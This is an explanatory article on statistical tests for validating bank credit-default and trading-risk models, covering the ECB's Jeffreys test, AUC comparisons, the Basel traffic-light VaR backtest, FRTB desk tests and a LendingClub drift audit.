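The calibration test starts from the Jeffreys prior, a Beta(½, ½) distribution that statisticians use when they want to assume little about an unknown probability. After $N$ customers and $D$ defaults, the distribution of the true PD becomes Beta($D$ + ½, $N$ − $D$ + ½). The p-value is the share of this distribution that lies at or below the bank's PD:

$$p = F_{\text{Beta}(D+1/2,\;N-D+1/2)}(\text{PD})$$

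The bank calculates a p-value for each grade and one for the whole portfolio. A small p-value means that the true probability of default (PD) is probably higher than the bank's estimate.

Suppose a grade has 1,000 customers and a PD of 4%, and 52 of them default. The p-value is 0.030. At a 5% significance level, a bank would conclude that its PD was too low, but at 1% it would not. The 5% cutoff falls between 50 defaults (p = 0.057) and 51 (p = 0.042). With 250 customers and 13 defaults, the default rate is the same 5.2% but the p-value is about 0.17.

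The test detects only underestimated risk. If 28 of the 1,000 customers had defaulted, the p-value would be 0.98 and the model would pass, because a high p-value never counts as a failure. Folpmers (2020), in *Probability of Default*, an article for risk managers, objects that this gives banks an incentive to overestimate PDs. Casellina, Chionsini and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic backtesting of probability of default models with regulatory data*, studied loans to small and medium-sized companies at 45 EU banks from 2017 to 2024, using data from the European Banking Authority, where they work. They found that the average PD was about 1.5 times the average default rate. Banks have other reasons to set high PDs, including the rules themselves, so the test may explain little of this gap. A one-sided test suits a supervisor worried about capital, but a lender that uses the same PDs to set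 prices needs to know about errors in both directions.

The bank also tests its final PD, after adding any regulatory floors and margins of conservatism. If a model's best estimate was 4% and the bank raised it to 5% for safety, 52 defaults give a p-value of 0.38. That result is reassuring about capital, but it provides little evidence about whether the model itself is calibrated.

### Discriminatory power: AUC now and at development

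To test the ranking, the bank compares the current AUC with the AUC when it first validated the model:

$$S = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{development}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{current}}}{s}$$

Here $s$ is the estimated standard error of the current AUC. The p-value is $1 - \Phi(S)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. If AUC was 0.75 at development and is now 0.72, with $s$ = 0.02, then $S$ = 1.5 and p = 0.067. This is some evidence of a decline, but it is not statistically significant at the 5% level.

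To calculate the standard error $s$, the bank first finds, for each defaulter, the share of non-defaulters whom the model rated as safer, counting ties as half. It divides the variance of these shares by the number of defaulters. It then does the same for the non-defaulters, using the share of defaulters whom the model rated as riskier than each one, adds the two results, and takes the square root. For the lender with three bands of 1,000 borrowers, $s$ is 0.017 in year one, and the term for the 150 defaulters makes up over 90% of $s^2$. AUC would have to fall by about 0.028 to produce a p-value below 5%. For a lender a tenth of the size, with 15 defaults, $s$ is 0.056 and AUC would have to fall by about 0.093.

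When there are few defaults, the bank may pool data from the current year and the two before it, and compare the result with that from three pooled years from the time of development. The same grade may correspond to different levels of risk in different years, so the bank first replaces each customer's grade with the share of customers rated the same or worse that year. It then calculates a single AUC from all three years. The instructions do not include this pooling option for the Jeffreys test.

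The formula treats the AUC at development as exact, although it was also estimated from a sample. If that AUC had a standard error of 0.02 too, the difference of 0.03 would have a standard error of 0.028, and the p-value would be 0.14 instead of 0.067. The bank also reports the variance of the development AUC, so the ECB can make this correction.

### Stability

The stability statistics describe how customers move between grades and how they are distributed across them. For migrations, the bank divides the total number of grades customers moved by the most they could have moved, separately for upgrades and downgrades. The calculation includes only customers who moved, so the statistic measures how far they moved, not how common moves were. The bank also submits the full table of moves and tests of whether, as expected, short moves are more common than long ones.

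The bank measures concentration with a Herfindahl index, which is 0 if every grade has the same number of customers and 1 if all customers are in one grade. Suppose the three-band lender's borrowers shift from 1,000 in each band to 200, 2,600 and 200. The index rises from 0 to 0.75, but the p-value is only 0.14 because the formula takes its sample size from the number of grades, not the number of customers. A change can reach significance more easily in a model with more grades. As with the population stability index, the direction of a shift does not affect the result.

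The doubled year, with twice the predicted defaults in every band, and the flat year, with 50 in each, produce very different results.

| | Doubled year | Flat year |
|---|---|---|
| Jeffreys p-value, 1% band | 0.002 | below 0.001 |
| Jeffreys p-value, 4% band | below 0.001 | 0.057 |
| Jeffreys p-value, 10% band | below 0.001 | above 0.999 |
| Jeffreys p-value, portfolio | below 0.001 | 0.49 |
| AUC test, $S$ | −0.9 | 9.2 |
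| AUC test, p-value | 0.82 | below 0.001 |

In the doubled year, every band fails the Jeffreys test, but the AUC test shows no problem. In the flat year, the portfolio as a whole passes the Jeffreys test and only the safest band fails at the 5% level, but the AUC test clearly shows that the ranking has collapsed. The concentration index is 0 in both years.

### Who sets the pass mark

The ECB collects p-values but does not set a significance level. The bank's validation staff separately give the model an overall verdict on a four-point scale, from "adequate with no deficiencies" to "severe deficiencies". The scale's numerical thresholds measure financial impact. For instance, a deficiency is severe if it could change the bank's risk-weighted exposures, the total on which its capital requirement is based, by 10% or more in either direction. The online portal also marks each submission as "Valid",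 "Observation" or "Failure", but this status appears to concern the uploaded template, not the model.

In the June 2026 edition of its guide to internal models, the ECB (2026) expects each bank to set its own thresholds for at least backtesting, ranking, overrides and stability. A p-value of 0.03 can therefore breach the threshold at one bank but not at another. If a result crosses a threshold, the bank should investigate and, if necessary, act.

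The results help the ECB decide which models to review first and challenge banks' conclusions about their own models, according to *Validation reporting on internal models for credit risk* (2019), its letter to bank boards. Comparable results may matter more now. Since October 2026, a material change to a model no longer automatically leads to an on-site investigation, and the ECB (2026) said when it announced the reform that it would concentrate on riskier cases, such as models that look like outliers in comparisons across banks.

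### Defaults in a recession are not independent

The Jeffreys test assumes that customers default independently of each other. In a recession many default at once, so default rates vary from year to year much more than the test allows for. Tasche (2003), in *A traffic lights approach to PD validation*, considered the ordinary binomial test unreliable for this reason. Casellina and colleagues found that the two tests gave identical results in their simulations.

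Tasche derived critical values from the model behind the Basel II capital rules, in which a borrower's creditworthiness depends partly on the economy and partly on the borrower's own luck. If $y$ is the state of the economy, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the PD in that state is

$$\text{PD}(y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\text{PD}) - \sqrt{\rho}\,y}{\sqrt{1-\rho}}\right)$$

The asset correlation $\rho$ sets how strongly the economy affects the PD. At $\rho$ = 0 the PD is the same every year. At $\rho$ = 5%, a PD of 4% rises to about 7.8% in a one-in-twenty bad year. For the grade with 1,000 customers, the bank would then reject its PD at about 80 defaults instead of 51. Even if the PD were right, there would be 52 or more defaults in about one year in four.

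Casellina and colleagues tested 2,250 combinations of bank, grade and year at the 5% level to estimate how much correlation between defaults affects the results in practice. The ordinary binomial test rejected 13.4% of the combinations, which held 16.7% of the money lent. Correcting for correlated defaults reduced that share of lending to between 2.9% and 3.5%. If the correction is right, correlation accounts for most of the apparent miscalibration.

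The size of the correction depends on assumptions that are hard to check. The paper also allows for the tendency of one bad year to follow another. With 200 borrowers, a PD of 5% and an asset correlation of 5%, strong persistence raises the critical number of defaults from 20 to 27. The number rises because persistence increases the variance of $y$ in the paper's version of the model. In other versions, which hold the variance at 1, persistence would not change the critical number for a single year. Casellina and colleagues chose their version to show how cautious the binomial test is, and do not claim that it is more realistic. They treat 16.7% as an upper bound.

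Correlated defaults are less of a problem for the AUC test. A recession that raises every borrower's odds of default by a similar factor hardly changes how borrowers rank by risk, though one that hits a single industry could change the ranking a lot.

### Many grades, and small ones

A bank that tests every grade will get some false alarms. With 17 grades, independent tests and correct PDs, the chance that at least one grade fails at the 5% level is about 58%. The simplest remedy is to divide the significance level by the number of tests. The bank would then reject a grade only if its p-value was below 0.003, and the example with 52 defaults would pass easily.

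*Validation of credit default probabilities via multiple testing procedures* (2010) applies more refined corrections to corporate default data with 17 rating classes. The corrected class-by-class tests and two joint tests of all the classes found miscalibration in every year from 2004 to 2008. For 2003, the only test to reject the PDs was one of the joint tests (p = 0.024). Testing by class shows the bank which PDs to correct, but it can miss small errors spread over many classes.

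Small grades are a bigger problem because the test often misses errors in them, and stricter significance levels make it miss more. Suppose the true PD is 5% and the bank uses 4%. The Jeffreys test at the 5% level would detect this about 46% of the time with 1,000 customers and about 13% of the time with 100. A quarter of the grades in the study of EU banks had 260 borrowers or fewer. More years of data help only to a degree. In his 2006 paper, Tasche examined a test based on five years of default rates. When the predicted PD was 2% and the true PD was 2.5%, the test rejected the prediction 19.6% of the time at a nominal 1% level and 30.1% of the time at a nominal 10% level.

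The Jeffreys test can also give counterintuitive results for portfolios with few or no defaults, as Folpmers (2022) warns in *Model Validation for Credit Risk*. A grade with five customers, a PD of 0.03% and no defaults has a p-value of 0.045, so at the 5% level the bank would have to conclude that its PD was too low. This happens because the Jeffreys prior assigns little probability to such a low PD, and five customers who repay are too little evidence to outweigh the prior.

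In very large grades, by contrast, trivial errors become statistically significant. One grade in the EU data had 9,493 borrowers, a PD of 1.54% and a default rate of 1.75%. It failed, and about €29 billion of lending counted as miscalibrated. If its default rate had been 0.042 percentage points lower, it would have passed, and the share of miscalibrated lending in 2023 would have been 13.5% instead of 17.2%. Casellina and colleagues therefore also calculated the effect on bank capital of raising every failing PD just enough to pass. The banks' combined Tier 1 ratio, which compares their core capital with their risk-weighted assets, would fall by 0.10 percentage points from an average of 15.7%, or by 0.04 after the correction for correlation. The combined figure hides a fall of 1.4 points at one bank.

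Passing a test with little power is weak evidence that a PD is prudent. Tasche (2020), in *Proving prediction prudence*, suggests that banks also test the opposite hypothesis, that the PD is too low or only just right, and call the PD prudent only if the data reject this. In the grade with 1,000 customers and a PD of 4%, 51 or more defaults would show at the 5% level that the PD is too low. By the same beta distribution, the bank would need 30 or fewer to show that it is prudent. Any number from 31 to 50 passes the ECB's test but leaves the question open. Tasche would also run both tests with large loans weighted more heavily. He would raise an alarm if the PD proved too low under either weighting, but would call it prudent only if it proved so under both. Schechtman (2017), in *Joint Validation of Credit Rating PDs under Default Correlation*, likewise limits the risk of approving a wrong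 model, and tests all the grades together while allowing for correlated defaults.

The ECB wrote in 2019 that it was aware of the limits of statistical tests, particularly in small samples, and would take them into account when interpreting the results. Under its 2026 guide, a lack of statistical evidence that a PD differs from the long-run default rate is not enough to conclude that there is no material difference. If the PDs of several neighbouring grades all differ from the default rates in the same direction, the ECB counts this as a systematic deviation even if none of the differences is statistically significant.

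### Long-run PDs and single years

Under EU rules, banks set the PDs they use for capital to the long-run average of one-year default rates, over a period with a representative mix of good and bad years. These PDs are not forecasts for the coming year, so a correct PD should be higher than the year's actual default rate in most good years and lower in a recession.

Suppose a grade of 1,000 customers has default rates of 2%, 2%, 3%, 3% and 10% over five years, and that these years are representative. The correct PD is the average, 4%, but a bank that uses it gets a p-value of practically zero in the fifth year. If the bank had used a PD of 3%, which is a quarter too low, it would have passed comfortably in each of the first four years. This seems to be the most serious flaw in the yearly test, because larger samples make it worse.

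Whether a one-year test is reasonable depends on how the model assigns grades. Some models move borrowers into riskier grades as the economy weakens, so the default rate within each grade stays fairly steady. A one-year test is reasonable for these models. Tasche's 2006 paper adds that the assumption of independent defaults may also be justified if the default probabilities reflect current conditions, since the estimates then already include much of what borrowers have in common. Other models keep borrowers in the same grade through good and bad years, so the grade's default rate moves with the economy.

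The ECB's guide expects banks to compare the average PD, before any margin of conservatism, with both the one-year default rate and the long-run average default rate. The comparison with the long-run average has fewer independent observations than it may seem, because banks often calculate one-year default rates over overlapping periods. Two periods that start three months apart share nine months of defaults. *A hypothesis test for the long-term calibration in rating systems* (2023) proposes a test for overlapping data.

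Repeated failures are also more informative than a single one. At one bank in the EU study, more than half of the lending to smaller companies was in failing grades every year from 2018 to 2024, and the share reached 85% in 2024. That pattern is hard to attribute to one recession. At another bank, all of this lending was in failing grades from 2021 to 2023 and none was in 2024. The cause could have been a temporary shock or a problem that the bank has since fixed, and the p-values are not enough to tell which.

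### What a fall in Gini costs

A bank can use an AUC test to judge whether its model's ranking has probably got worse, but not whether the decline is large enough to matter. *The impact of deterioration in rating-model discriminatory power on expected losses*, an article in the *Journal of Risk Model Validation*, converts a fall in the Gini coefficient into a rise in expected credit loss. A bank can then decide how much extra loss it would accept and calculate the fall in Gini that should breach its standards. The method makes simplifying assumptions that keep the calculation easy but make it less accurate and detailed.

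The three-band lender illustrates this conversion. Suppose it declines everyone in the riskiest band and lends to the other 2,000 applicants, of whom 50 default in year one. Its Gini then falls by a tenth, from 0.421 to 0.379, while the overall default rate stays at 5%. If the number of defaults in each band moves a tenth of the way towards its level in the flat year, the bands now have 14, 41 and 95 defaults. The lender therefore has 55 defaults among its loans. At €5,000 each, its losses rise from €250,000 to €275,000. If the Gini fell to zero, it would have 100 defaults and lose €500,000. A lender that will tolerate 10% more losses should therefore act when its Gini falls by 0.042.

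The lender would have trouble noticing a fall of 0.042 in Gini, which is a fall of 0.021 in AUC. Even if it could observe the outcomes of all 3,000 applicants, including those it declined, $S$ would be 1.13 and the p-value 0.13. Pooling three such years would bring the p-value down to about 0.025, but by then the lender would have used the weaker ranking for three years. To act sooner, it would have to accept a higher significance level and more false alarms.

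## The Basel traffic light for trading-risk models

Banks use models to forecast losses on the shares, bonds and derivatives they trade. They can check these forecasts the next day, whereas they wait a year to learn whether their default predictions were right. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, where central banks and bank supervisors agree on international standards, introduced a common test for trading-risk models in 1996. The test fixes both the thresholds and the consequences of crossing them, whereas the ECB lets each bank choose its own pass mark for default models.

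### A forecast that should fail on 1% of days

Value-at-risk (VaR) is a loss that a bank should exceed on only a small, stated share of days. If one-day 99% VaR is $10 million, the model gives a 1% chance of losing more than $10 million tomorrow. A day with a larger loss is called an exception. Over 250 trading days, about a year, a correct model has 2.5 exceptions on average.

Counting exceptions checks only calibration. VaR changes daily with the bank's positions and the markets, but the predicted chance of an exception is always 1%, so there is nothing to rank. The count is also a weak check, equivalent to calibration-in-the-large. A bank could pass with a useless model that reports an enormous VaR on 98% of days and zero on the other 2%, chosen at random. The bank would lose money on about half of the zero days, so exceptions would occur on about 1% of all days, as predicted.

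VaR applies to the positions a bank holds at the end of a day, but traders keep buying and selling the next day. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) therefore urges banks to compare VaR with both the actual profit or loss and the hypothetical profit or loss they would have made if they had kept their positions unchanged. Fee income can hide an exception in the actual figure, and losses on new trades can cause one unrelated to the model.

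### Error rates and the three zones

If a model has a true exception rate $p$ and the days are independent, the number of exceptions $X$ in 250 days follows the binomial distribution:

$$P(X=k)=\binom{250}{k}p^k(1-p)^{250-k}$$

A correct model has $p$ = 0.01, and its chances of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 exceptions in a year are 8.1%, 20.5%, 25.7%, 21.5% and 13.4%. It therefore has four or fewer exceptions in 89.2% of years and five or more in 10.8%. A model that covers only 98% of days has $p$ = 0.02 and has four or fewer exceptions in 43.9% of years.

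The Committee put 0 to 4 exceptions in a green zone, 5 to 9 in a yellow zone and 10 or more in a red zone. A bank's capital requirement for trading risk was its average ten-day VaR times a multiplier that depended on the number of exceptions.

| Exceptions | Zone | Multiplier | Correct model has this many or more | 98% model has fewer | 97% model has fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Green | 3.00 | | | |
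| 5 | Yellow | 3.40 | 10.8% | 43.9% | 12.8% |
| 6 | Yellow | 3.50 | 4.1% | 61.6% | 23.7% |
| 7 | Yellow | 3.65 | 1.4% | 76.4% | 37.5% |
| 8 | Yellow | 3.75 | 0.4% | 86.9% | 52.4% |
| 9 | Yellow | 3.85 | 0.1% | 93.4% | 66.3% |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 | 0.03% | 97.0% | 77.9% |

The table shows why the Committee rejected a single pass mark. If models failed at five or more exceptions, one correct model in nine would fail, and 44% of models with 98% coverage would still pass. If they failed only at ten or more, a correct model would almost never fail, but 97% of models with 98% coverage would pass. Passing such models matters because, if daily results are normally distributed, a model with 98% coverage understates VaR by about 12%, and one with 97% coverage by about 19%.

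The yellow zone starts at five exceptions, the smallest number for which a correct model has that many or fewer at least 95% of the time. The false alarm rate is 10.8% rather than 5% because five exceptions already count as yellow. Over ten years of quarterly counts, a correct model has at least a 68% chance of being in the yellow zone one or more times.

### What an exception costs

The multipliers are meant to bring a model back to 99% coverage. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest 98% coverage. Under a normal distribution, the 99th percentile is about 1.13 times the 98th, and multiplying 3 by this ratio gives 3.40. The same calculation gives every other multiplier in the table to within 0.03. The Committee wrote that it had also allowed for fat tails (extreme losses being more common than a normal distribution implies), but the multipliers show little sign of this.

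Because the penalty is graded, its average is close to the increase each model needs. If supervisors always applied it, a correct model would have an average of 0.05 added to its multiplier of 3.00 through bad luck. The average penalty would be about 0.32 for a model with 98% coverage, which needs 0.40, and about 0.63 for one with 97% coverage, which needs 0.71. A single cutoff with a single penalty could not match all three this closely.

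In the yellow zone, the increase applies unless the bank can show that its model is sound. The burden of proof is on the bank, which should document and explain every exception. The Basel Committee sorts the possible explanations by how much they reflect on the model:

- The model's basic integrity has failed, for instance because an overseas office reported its positions incorrectly. The increase should apply, and in severe cases the supervisor should consider withdrawing permission to use the model.
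- The model is too imprecise, for instance because it omits a risk. Every model has some of this problem, but the increase should apply if a bank has more of it than others.
- The bank was unlucky, or markets moved in a way that past data did not suggest. The supervisor can waive the increase.
- The bank lost money on trades it made during the day. The model may be fine, but the supervisor should still consider an increase.

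The size of the loss also matters here, because the count treats a loss just above VaR the same as one five times as large. In the red zone, the increase is automatic unless a sudden change in market behaviour causes many exceptions for the same reason. The Committee wanted supervisors to allow this exemption only "under the most extraordinary circumstances".

The Basel scheme is a much more complete trigger than the 0.10 and 0.25 cut-offs for the population stability index. A bank knows the thresholds, their error rates and the capital penalty before the year begins. Neither the bank nor its supervisor can change the thresholds after seeing the results, and the bank can argue its case only where the evidence is ambiguous.

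### Kupiec's and Christoffersen's tests

Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*, proposed a formal test of the count. It compares how likely the observed number of exceptions is under the observed rate and under the promised rate $p$. For $x$ exceptions in $n$ days,

$$LR = 2\ln\frac{(x/n)^x(1-x/n)^{n-x}}{p^x(1-p)^{n-x}}$$

If the model is correct, $LR$ approximately follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, so values above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level. With 250 days and $p$ = 0.01, six exceptions give 3.56 and seven give 5.50. Zero exceptions give 5.03, so a model with none also fails, and its VaR is probably too high. The traffic light is one-sided, like the ECB's Jeffreys test for default models, so it never penalises a bank for overstating risk.

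The approximation is poor with so few exceptions. A correct model fails Kupiec's test in about 9.5% of years instead of the intended 5%, mostly because it has no exceptions. A model with 98% coverage fails the test in only 24% of years, but it reaches at least the yellow zone in 56%.

Neither method accounts for when the exceptions happen. Jose Lopez, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, points out that a model can have the right coverage on average but the wrong coverage at any given time. Suppose a model has a 0.5% chance of an exception on each of 225 calm days and a 5.5% chance on each of 25 turbulent days. The expected total is 2.5, the correct number, but the model badly understates risk on the turbulent days, when the bank most needs an accurate estimate.

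Christoffersen (1998), in *Evaluating interval forecasts*, argued that coverage should be right given what the forecaster knew at the time. If it is, an exception today does not make one tomorrow more likely. His test for clustering estimates the chance of an exception after a normal day, $\pi_{01}$, and after an exception, $\pi_{11}$, and asks whether two separate rates fit the data much better than one common rate $\pi$:

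$$LR_{\text{ind}} = 2\ln\frac{(1-\pi_{01})^{n_{00}}\,\pi_{01}^{n_{01}}\,(1-\pi_{11})^{n_{10}}\,\pi_{11}^{n_{11}}}{(1-\pi)^{n_{00}+n_{10}}\,\pi^{n_{01}+n_{11}}}$$

Here $n_{01}$ is the number of times an exception followed a normal day, and the other counts are defined similarly. Suppose two banks have four exceptions each. Both are in the green zone and pass Kupiec's test, with a value of 0.77. If the first bank's exceptions were weeks apart, its clustering statistic is 0.13, but if the second bank's came on four consecutive days in the middle of the year, its statistic is 23.5, far above 3.84. An analyst can add the two statistics to test the count and the timing jointly.

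Clustered exceptions can use up a bank's capital before it has time to raise more or sell its positions. Clustering also makes the traffic light's error rates inaccurate, because they assume independent days. Suppose exceptions came only in runs of five, with one run every two years on average. The long-run exception rate would still be 1%, but the bank would have at least one run, and so be in the yellow zone or worse, in about 39% of years. It would have two or more runs, and so be in the red zone, in about 9% of years, compared with 0.03% if days were independent.

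Christoffersen's test checks only whether an exception on one day changes the chance of another the next day, so it can miss clusters whose exceptions are several days apart. In *Evaluating Banks' Value-at-Risk Models during the COVID-19 Crisis*, Anderson and Mawhirter (2023) found that a trading desk's exceptions in the past ten business days helped predict further ones, especially during the pandemic. In *Evaluating interval forecasts of high-frequency financial data*, Clements and Taylor (2003) showed that the test is also unsuitable when volatility follows a regular cycle, as it can within the trading day, and proposed a regression-based test instead.

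### March 2020

When markets crashed at the start of the pandemic, many banks had clusters of exceptions at once. *Banks' Backtesting Exceptions during the COVID-19 Crash* (Abboud, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) counted 57 at nine of the largest US banks in the first quarter of 2020. That is an average of 6.3 per bank, compared with about 0.6 if the models had been correct. Because exceptions stay in the count for a year, the higher multipliers could have lasted well after markets calmed.

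Regulators acted before they had established the cause. In the United States, they let banks keep their end-of-2019 multipliers until 30 September 2020, which reduced required capital by about $3.3 billion, or 9% of the total for trading risk. After collecting data from the banks, they decided to exclude every exception between 6 and 27 March 2020. Exceptions outside those dates still counted because they mostly came from month-end valuation adjustments or risks specific to one bank.

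Other regulators offset the penalty. In the United Kingdom, the Bank of England's *Statement on VAR back-testing exceptions temporary approach* (2020) allowed banks to subtract the penalty from the capital required for risks that VaR leaves out. The ECB (2020) lowered a second multiplier, which supervisors set by judgement. EU law did not give supervisors full discretion to ignore exceptions, so legislators had to change it. *Regulation (EU) 2020/873* (2020), from the European Parliament and Council, called the backtesting requirement "highly procyclical", meaning it raises capital requirements just when banks are under stress. The regulation let supervisors exclude exceptions that occurred in 2020 and 2021 and did not result from deficiencies in the model.

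The main evidence that the banks' models were not at fault is a comparison with simple benchmarks. Abboud and colleagues applied several standard VaR models to a portfolio split equally among shares, government bonds and corporate bonds. The best, which updated its volatility estimate daily, had six exceptions in the quarter, while models based on the past distribution of returns had nine. The banks averaged 6.3 on much more complicated portfolios, which is about as good as the best benchmark. The comparison makes the banks' models look somewhat better than they are, because banks tend to set VaR cautiously, which reduces exceptions.

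This is good evidence that the banks' models were no worse than the available alternatives, but all of them were badly calibrated that month. Part of the problem was avoidable. Banks sometimes take a week or more to load new market data, and when the researchers gave the best benchmark week-old data and did not update its parameters after 2019, it had eleven exceptions instead of six. The 1996 framework suggested that, after a sudden change in markets, a supervisor might simply require the bank to update its model as fast as it safely could. Doing that instead of excluding the whole period would have kept some pressure on slow banks.

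### Desk-level tests and profit and loss attribution

The Basel Committee has since replaced the 1996 rules with the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB). Capital now depends on expected shortfall, the average loss on the days when losses exceed a given percentile, and the model must use data from a period of stress. This makes capital less likely to jump in a crisis. The backtest still counts VaR exceptions. The Committee's *Internal models approach* keeps the same zone boundaries (yellow is now called amber) and sets the multiplier between 1.50 and 2.00, so the penalties are almost the same in relative terms. A day with missing data counts as an exception, so banks gain nothing by failing to report.

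The larger change is that each trading desk must now qualify separately. A desk with more than 12 exceptions at 99% VaR in a year, or more than 30 at 97.5%, must calculate capital with the regulators' standard formula instead of its own model. The 12-exception limit is lenient. A desk whose losses exceed its 99% VaR on 5% of days, five times too often, would break the limit in only about 48% of years. A desk with a correct model would almost never break it, which matters when a bank tests dozens of desks and any desk that fails loses the use of its model.

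Each desk must also pass a profit and loss attribution test. Risk models often simplify how a position gains or loses value, so the bank calculates each day's hypothetical profit or loss twice, once with the risk model and once with the pricing systems its traders use. It compares the two series over 250 days. The Spearman correlation measures how similarly the two series rank the days from worst to best. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between their cumulative distributions, shows whether gains and losses are of similar size overall.

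| Zone | Spearman correlation | Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Above 0.80 | and below 0.09 |
| Amber | All other results | |
| Red | Below 0.70 | or above 0.12 |

A model can fail one of these two measures and pass the other, much as with ranking and calibration. If the risk model showed half the true gain or loss every day, the correlation would be 1, but with normally distributed results the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic would be about 0.16, which is in the red zone. If the model produced the right amounts on the wrong days, the statistic would be 0 and the correlation would be close to 0. The test also uses every day's result, so it can detect a problem that two or three exceptions a year would not reveal. But it does not check the forecasts, because both series use market prices that the bank already knows.

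A red desk must use the standard formula until it returns to the green zone and meets the limits on exceptions. An amber desk keeps its model but adds a capital surcharge. This test's error rates are less clear than those of the traffic light. The Committee gives p-values of 0.264 and 0.055 for the two Kolmogorov-Smirnov thresholds, but these apply to two independent samples, whereas here both series describe the same positions on the same days. A sound model should therefore trigger fewer false alarms than the p-values imply.

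The Basel Committee's *Early lessons from the Covid-19 pandemic on the Basel reforms* (2021) explains that, in extraordinary circumstances, the new rules let supervisors allow desks to keep their models after failing either test, but that this discretion does not cover the bank-wide count. Abboud and colleagues read the rules as also allowing flexibility over the bank-wide multiplier.

Few banks may end up taking these tests. The EU has postponed the rules, and the ECB's 2026 guide has separate chapters for old and new trading-risk models. The US proposal has no implementation deadline (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026, *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*). Bank of Montreal and UBS are already under the new rules and chose the standard formula (Wood, 2026, *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve*). Risk managers expect planned reforms to increase the use of internal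 models only slightly (Wilkes, 2026, *FRTB revamp won't restore models to past glory, risk managers say*). The tests are only one possible reason for banks not to use internal models, but a bank that finds them too costly can avoid them by giving up its model.

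## Consumer loans whose ranking held while default rates rose

With consumer loans, unlike VaR forecasts, a lender can check ranking as well as calibration. At LendingClub, a US online platform for personal loans, the recorded default rate was about 50% higher for loans made in 2016 than for those made in 2013, yet models built on the older loans ranked the newer ones just as well. In the mortgage crisis of 2007–2009, default rates at a given credit score rose severalfold, but borrowers with higher scores still defaulted less often.

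### Testing 2013 models on 2016 loans

Shoeibi and colleagues applied their checks, described earlier, to LendingClub data to tell a base-rate shift from relationship drift. They trained a logistic regression, a random forest and gradient-boosted trees (the last two combine many decision trees) on 134,804 loans from 2013, then used the models to predict defaults among 293,057 loans from 2016. The default rate was 15.6% in 2013 and 23.3% in 2016.

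All three ranked loans weakly, but AUC did not fall for any of them. It ranged from 0.612 to 0.652 on 2013 loans held back from training, and from 0.622 to 0.659 on the 2016 loans.

The predicted probabilities of default (PDs) were much too low. Expected calibration error (ECE) was between 0.071 and 0.081, about the size of the rise in the default rate. A single intercept shift cut ECE by 64% to 93%, to between 0.005 and 0.029. If only the base rate had changed, every borrower's odds of default would have risen by a factor of 1.64, so a PD of 10% should have become 15.4%.

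The Brier score worsened by between 0.047 and 0.049, an increase of more than a third. As in the doubled year of the three-band lender, almost all of the increase came from the uncertainty term, which rose by 0.047.

### Five layers and seven rules

The audit has five layers. Shoeibi and colleagues fixed the thresholds, and the rules for interpreting them, before the first official run.

| Layer | Threshold | Result for 2016 |
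|---|---|---|
| AUC of the old model | Stable if it drops by less than 0.02, degraded at 0.05 or more | Rose by 0.007 to 0.017 |
| Oracle gap | Small below 0.02, large at 0.05 or more | 0.008 to 0.016 |
| Calibration | Poor if ECE is above 0.05, the intercept is beyond ±0.5, or the slope is outside 0.8–1.25 | Poor, but a new intercept fixed most of it |
| Link between each input and default | Low instability up to 2 times the noise level, high from 3 times | 2.5 times for numeric inputs, 1.4 for categorical |
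| Planted drift | Detected if it raises the oracle gap by at least 0.05, and more drift gives a larger gap | Clear only at the strongest level, and only for random forests |

The oracle gap is the AUC a lender would gain by training on the new loans. The fresh models were trained on 80% of the 2016 loans (234,445), far more than the old models were, so part of this small gap may come from the extra data.

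For the fourth layer, they measured how well each input alone ranks borrowers, then compared how much this changed between years with how much it changed between random splits of the same data. The result for numeric inputs was borderline. An alternative measure based on Spearman correlations gave a change 4.8 times the noise level, which would have counted as high, but they had not chosen this measure in advance and report it only as a caveat.

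The rules turn combinations of results into readings. More than one rule can apply.

| Rule | Pattern | Reading and suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| A | AUC stable, oracle gap small, input links stable | No evidence of strong relationship drift. Continue routine monitoring |
| B | Calibration poor, but a new intercept fixes most of it | Mainly a base-rate shift. Try recalibration before retraining |
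| C | AUC stable, but oracle gap large or input links unstable | Possible local relationship drift, hidden because other inputs carry the same information. Recalibrate and investigate |
| D | Calibration still poor after a new intercept, and oracle gap large | Possibly both kinds of drift. Retrain or escalate |
| E | Planted drift not detected at medium or strong level | The checks are inadequate. Make no strong claims |
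| F | Planted drift detected only at strong level | Subtle drift may be present. Interpret "no drift" cautiously |
| G | Everything stable, and planted drift detected | Limited evidence of harmful drift |

The 2016 loans fit rule B, though rule F limits how much anyone can conclude from them. The audit also compared two types of loan from 2013, and the default rate was 16.4% for debt consolidation and 13.2% for credit-card refinancing. AUC was stable between these two groups as well, and the pattern was close to rule A.

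Fixing the thresholds first makes a bad result harder to explain away, as with the Basel zones. The Basel Committee calculated how often a sound model would fall in each zone, but nobody has done this for these thresholds, which Shoeibi and colleagues call heuristic. They tried nearby values for the AUC, oracle-gap and ECE thresholds, and the overall interpretation stayed the same.

In the flat year, AUC fell to 0.5, which means the model ranked borrowers no better than chance. If no other input could separate good borrowers from bad, the oracle gap would be close to zero, and none of rules A to D would cover the case. A deployer that adopts the rules should add one for a large fall in AUC with a small oracle gap.

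The intercept threshold also needs care, because the audit estimates intercept and slope together, which can make the intercept misleading. On the 2016 loans, the random forests had an intercept of about −0.04, which looks nearly perfect, but their PDs were clearly too low. On the 2013 loans, where the average prediction should have been about right, the intercept was about −0.61 and would have failed the threshold. The random forests' slope was also outside the accepted range in both years (0.58 and 0.64), so it reflects how random forests behave on these data rather than drift.

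### How much drift the audit could miss

A finding of "no large relationship drift" is informative only if the test can detect such drift, so Shoeibi and colleagues added drift to a copy of the 2016 data. They relabelled loans using a fixed rule based on the borrower's debt-to-income ratio and credit score, at three strengths that changed 1.5%, 4.6% and 9.2% of the outcomes, and measured the oracle gap each time.

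The gap grew with every step, as expected, but the medium level raised the average gap by 0.021, short of the required 0.05. That level would change the outcomes of about 13,500 borrowers if applied to all the 2016 loans. Real drift of that size could have been present without crossing the threshold.

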